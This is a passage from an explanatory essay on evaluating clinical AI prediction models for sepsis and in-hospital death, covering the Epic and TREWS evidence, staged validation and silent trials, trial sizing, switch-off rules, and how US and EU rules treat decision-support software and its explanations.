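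Even with a good AUROC, most alerts are false. When Wong and colleagues set each system's threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged visits involved sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory, so one hospital can't copy another's setting. The 60% excludes patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because the model is unreliable for them. They made up 30% of all cases at Michigan, so the model caught about 42% of the total there.

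None of these three evaluations measured whether the alerts helped patients.

### TREWS

The TREWS studies looked at patients' outcomes. HealthDay's *Early Warning System Can Identify Sepsis Patients* (2022) reports that Roy Adams and colleagues followed 590,736 patients whom the system monitored in five hospitals. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* reports that when TREWS flags a patient, it lists the reasons for the alert. A clinician can then record whether the patient has sepsis. Clinicians confirmed 38% of the alerts they evaluated.

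The main analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis. After adjustment for differences between the groups, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a review, also gives the relative reduction, 18.7%, so mortality was roughly 14% with prompt confirmation and 18% without it. A companion study found that doctors ordered antibiotics more than an hour earlier when they evaluated the alert promptly.

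TREWS was running for all of these patients. The study compared clinicians who responded quickly with clinicians who didn't, and it did not assign them to respond quickly or slowly. Suppose the alerts have no effect, but on quiet shifts staff confirm 70% of them promptly and 14% of patients die, while on busy shifts they confirm 30% promptly and 20% of patients die. With 1,000 patients on each kind of shift, mortality is 15.8% among the promptly confirmed (158 of 1,000) and 18.2% among the rest (182 of 1,000), a difference of 2.4 points. Adjustment removes this bias only if the records show how busy the shift was. If staff respond fastest to the patients who look worst, the bias could run the other way, and the real benefit would then be larger than 3.3 points.

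*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* calls this study a trial and suggests that TREWS did better than Epic's model largely because nurses and intensive-care doctors helped design it. That may well be right, but the article also lists other differences, including the training data, the definition of the target and the support each hospital gave, and no study has separated their effects.

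The effect of the listed reasons is just as unclear. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports interviews with 20 clinicians who used TREWS at a 285-bed community hospital, where an older alert had popped up whenever a patient met fixed criteria. AMA's *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts* attributes the high response rate to clinicians' trust in the alerts. Neither interviews nor response rates can show what would have happened if TREWS had sent the same alerts without reasons.

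### The evidence in order

Hundreds of hospitals adopted the Epic model before anyone outside Epic had published a test of it. It is safer to start with checks that need few resources and can't harm anyone, so that a bad model fails before it is used on patients.

| Step | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of inputs, prediction time and cohort | Whether the published score could occur in real use | How the model does anywhere else |
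| Test on other hospitals and later years | How well the ranking holds up | Whether the next hospital will be similar |
| Calibration and subgroup results | Whether the risks are right, and for whom | Groups with too few patients to measure |
| Tests of the explanation | Whether the chart reflects the model | Whether the chart helps anyone |
| Silent trial | Performance on live data and the number of alerts | What clinicians will do with them |
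| Study of clinicians, including wrong advice | Whether they follow right advice and reject wrong advice | Effects on patients, and habits formed over months |
| Controlled trial | Whether patients do better | Which part of the system helped |
| Monitoring with a switch-off rule | Whether performance lasts | Harms too small or slow to stand out |

A hypothetical company offers a hospital a model that predicts death. The model has an AUROC of 0.87 on MIMIC-III and displays a SHAP chart with each prediction, but the company has not completed any of the eight steps. The hospital has 2,000 suitable intensive-care stays a year, of which 240 end in death.

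Before starting, the hospital has to decide what staff will do with a prediction. For example, a senior doctor could review, within two hours, every patient whose predicted risk is above a threshold. If staff instead discussed withdrawing treatment from these patients, a prediction could cause the death it predicted. A patient with a high predicted risk could lose her life support and die, and the records would then show a correct prediction.

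The audit checks when each input entered the record. For example, it might show that coders assigned some of the diagnosis codes after discharge, and that the AUROC falls to 0.84 without them. The audit should also check which patients the score covers. If the developers trained the model only on stays of at least 48 hours, the hospital shouldn't run it on the first day of a stay.

Next, the hospital runs the model on its own records from the past two years, with 4,000 stays and 480 deaths. The AUROC is 0.81, and with that many deaths the 95% confidence interval is about 0.79 to 0.83. A small hospital with 300 stays and 36 deaths would get an interval from about 0.72 to 0.90, too wide to tell a good model from a mediocre one, so it would need to pool its data with similar hospitals. Getting a model to run on another hospital's records can also be difficult. *Transportability and Implementation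 Challenges of Early Warning Scores for Septic Shock* (Niemantsverdriet, Varkila and colleagues, 2022) describes trouble with the choice of patients, the inputs and the outcome when applying an existing score, TREWScore, to MIMIC-III and a second intensive-care dataset.

The hospital can use the same records to check calibration. If the model predicts 600 deaths and 480 occur, the hospital can recalibrate it and then look at subgroups. The Tufts results show why one overall figure isn't enough. At a single threshold, the Epic model caught 67% of sepsis cases in patients over 69 but 35% in patients under 34. It also wrongly flagged 32% of the older patients without sepsis and less than 1% of the younger ones. The 35% is imprecise because the younger group had only 54 cases.

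Developers can check the SHAP chart with the removal tests and the direct tests for shortcuts described earlier. If the chart's lactate bar combines the test result with the fact that someone ordered the test, they can split it into two bars. If the chart still fails, the hospital can drop it and keep the model, but a faithful chart doesn't justify keeping an inaccurate model.

### Silent trials

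In a silent trial, the model runs on live data but clinicians don't see the output. This catches faults that tests on archived data miss, such as laboratory results that arrive too late for the model to use. It also gives a realistic count of alerts. At Tufts, the Epic model's scores passed the alert threshold in 13.6% of predictions during the first two hours after admission and in 1.7% to 2.9% later. Most of the burden would therefore have fallen on the staff who receive new patients.

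Testing a model silently, with its alerts hidden from clinicians, also keeps the alerts from affecting the measured results. The Sepsis-3 label depends partly on orders for a culture and antibiotics. A visible alert can prompt a doctor to place those orders, so a false alarm may end up recorded as a case of sepsis. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results, because their alerts were live. They found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch to the new version, which is reassuring, but the old version had already been sending alerts for years. They would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the models for care.

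The imagined hospital would see about 120 deaths in six months of silent running, enough to estimate the AUROC to within about 0.05. At the hospital's threshold, the model would flag about 100 patients in that time, or about four a week, and 40 of the 100 would die. The senior doctors could then judge whether they have time for four extra reviews a week, but they wouldn't yet know whether the reviews would save anyone.

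### Clinicians, then patients

The hospital's doctors should then work through written or simulated cases, some without the model, some with its prediction alone and some with both the prediction and the chart. Some of the predictions must be wrong in ways the earlier steps suggest are likely, such as a high risk for a well patient who had many tests. A study with only correct predictions would have missed the harm that biased models did in the experiment described earlier. If the chart makes doctors accept more wrong predictions without helping them use the right ones, the hospital should leave the chart out of the trial.

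Few sepsis alarms have been tested in trials. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a review of systems for emergency care, found that only 3 of its 11 studies examined the alerts' real-world results. One was a before-and-after comparison, another was the TREWS study, and the third was a randomized trial in Thailand. In that trial, 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% under standard care. This is good evidence that the alert sped up treatment, though faster treatment doesn't guarantee that more patients survive.

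A trial with death as its outcome needs many patients. The imagined model flags about 200 patients a year, and 80 of them die. Suppose that the senior review lowers their mortality from 40% to 33%, about the same relative reduction as in the TREWS study. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, a trial needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.33 × 0.67) / 0.07² ≈ 740

flagged patients in each group, or 1,480 in total. The hospital would need more than seven years on its own, while ten similar hospitals could finish in about nine months. They would probably have to randomize whole units instead of patients, because a doctor who learns something from one alert may use it on the next patient too, and that raises the number further. To learn what the chart contributes, the trial would also need a third group that sees predictions without it.

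The case for a full trial is much stronger when a model's prediction changes a patient's treatment than when a hospital only wants to forecast how many beds it will need. A good silent trial is probably enough for the bed forecast.

Once the model is in routine use, someone needs the authority to turn it off and a rule for when to do so. Discussing the Epic model, Singh similarly called for models that hospitals can easily test and turn off if they aren't useful. The rule has to allow for chance, because the imagined hospital expects only 20 deaths a month, and the monthly ratio of observed to predicted deaths will often be off by 30% or more even if nothing has changed. Over a year, chance accounts for only about 12% in either direction, but a year is a long time to leave a broken model running. A sensible rule would therefore combine a slow check on deaths with a fast check on the data,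 such as switching the model off the same day if heart rate is missing for more than 5% of patients. Deaths are also a poor guide by themselves if the alerts work, since patients whom the reviews save will look like false alarms.

### What American law requires

American law mainly distinguishes software that is a medical device from software that isn't. Since 2016, a federal statute has excluded decision support software from the definition of a device if it meets four criteria. It must not analyze medical images, signals or patterns of repeated measurements. It must use medical information, either about a patient or from sources such as guidelines. It must support a health professional's decision, not replace it. And it must let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that he or she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

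The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that fails any of these criteria. It interprets them in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that it issued that January and lists as final. The criteria are law, but the guidance isn't binding. In the text, transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), the FDA uses "should" to mean that something is recommended but not required.

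On this reading, most models in intensive care are devices. The FDA's examples include software that analyzes a patient's records to detect sepsis and raises an alarm, software that uses hourly oxygen and heart-rate measurements to warn of deterioration, and software that predicts death in hospital from nearly real-time measurements to guide an immediate escalation of care. But the FDA doesn't intend to enforce device requirements for software that estimates the risk of death 90 days or a year after a lung transplant to help with planning before the operation. The transplant software and the software that predicts death in hospital both output a probability of death, but they differ in their inputs and urgency.

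The FDA takes urgency into account because of automation bias. It reasons that a professional who has to act at once is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, so in its view software for time-critical decisions can't meet the fourth criterion, whatever explanation it shows. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that the FDA still hasn't said when a decision becomes time-critical, so it may be unclear whether the imagined model, with its two-hour review, would qualify. But if the model uses hourly vital signs, the FDA would probably treat them as a pattern, which would make the model a device either way.

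For software that isn't time-critical, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language what the software is for, which inputs it needs, how they built and validated it, and which patients supplied the data. The software should also show relevant facts about the individual patient, including missing or unexpected values. In one example, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails the fourth criterion partly because doctors can't see the key variables that influenced its recommendations.

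In late 2023 the federal health department finalized a separate rule for the record software that hospitals buy. It required developers of certified software to let users see standard facts about the predictive models they supply, such as the intended use, the training data and the results of any external validation. In December 2025 the department proposed dropping these requirements.

### Europe, and the reporting guidelines

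The European Union's AI Act, as passed in 2024, treats AI in medical devices as high-risk if an outside body must certify the device. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, document the data and state the system's accuracy. They must also design the system so that the people overseeing it can interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias and override it. These legal duties apply only from the dates the law sets for each kind of system.

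Researchers have their own guidelines, which are voluntary unless a journal requires them. TRIPOD+AI (2024) is a checklist for papers about prediction models, and both Wong and colleagues and Dutta and colleagues followed it. DECIDE-AI (2022) is for studies of the first small-scale use of an AI system on real patients, which should report how clinicians used the system and what errors occurred. Both guidelines cover what to report, not how well a model must perform, so a paper can follow TRIPOD+AI perfectly even if its model is unfit for use in any hospital.

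### Do any of these rules test the explanation?

None of them explicitly requires evidence that an explanation is faithful to the model, or that clinicians make better decisions with it. The FDA comes closest. It expects doctors to see the variables that influenced a recommendation, and says developers may sometimes need usability testing to find out whether their approach meets the fourth criterion. But usability testing can only show whether doctors understand a chart of those variables, not whether the model used them.

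The American criteria may encourage untested explanations. Software that isn't used for urgent decisions and meets the other three criteria can fall outside device regulation if it shows the basis for its recommendations. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to add a SHAP chart but no comparable reason to test it. The European duty to make output interpretable also gives them little reason to test explanations.

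Hospitals can close part of this gap themselves when they buy software. They can ask the developer for the results of removal tests on the explanation and for a comparison of clinicians working with and without the explanation, including on cases where the model is wrong. If the developer has neither, the hospital can still test the model's predictions and switch off the explanation chart.
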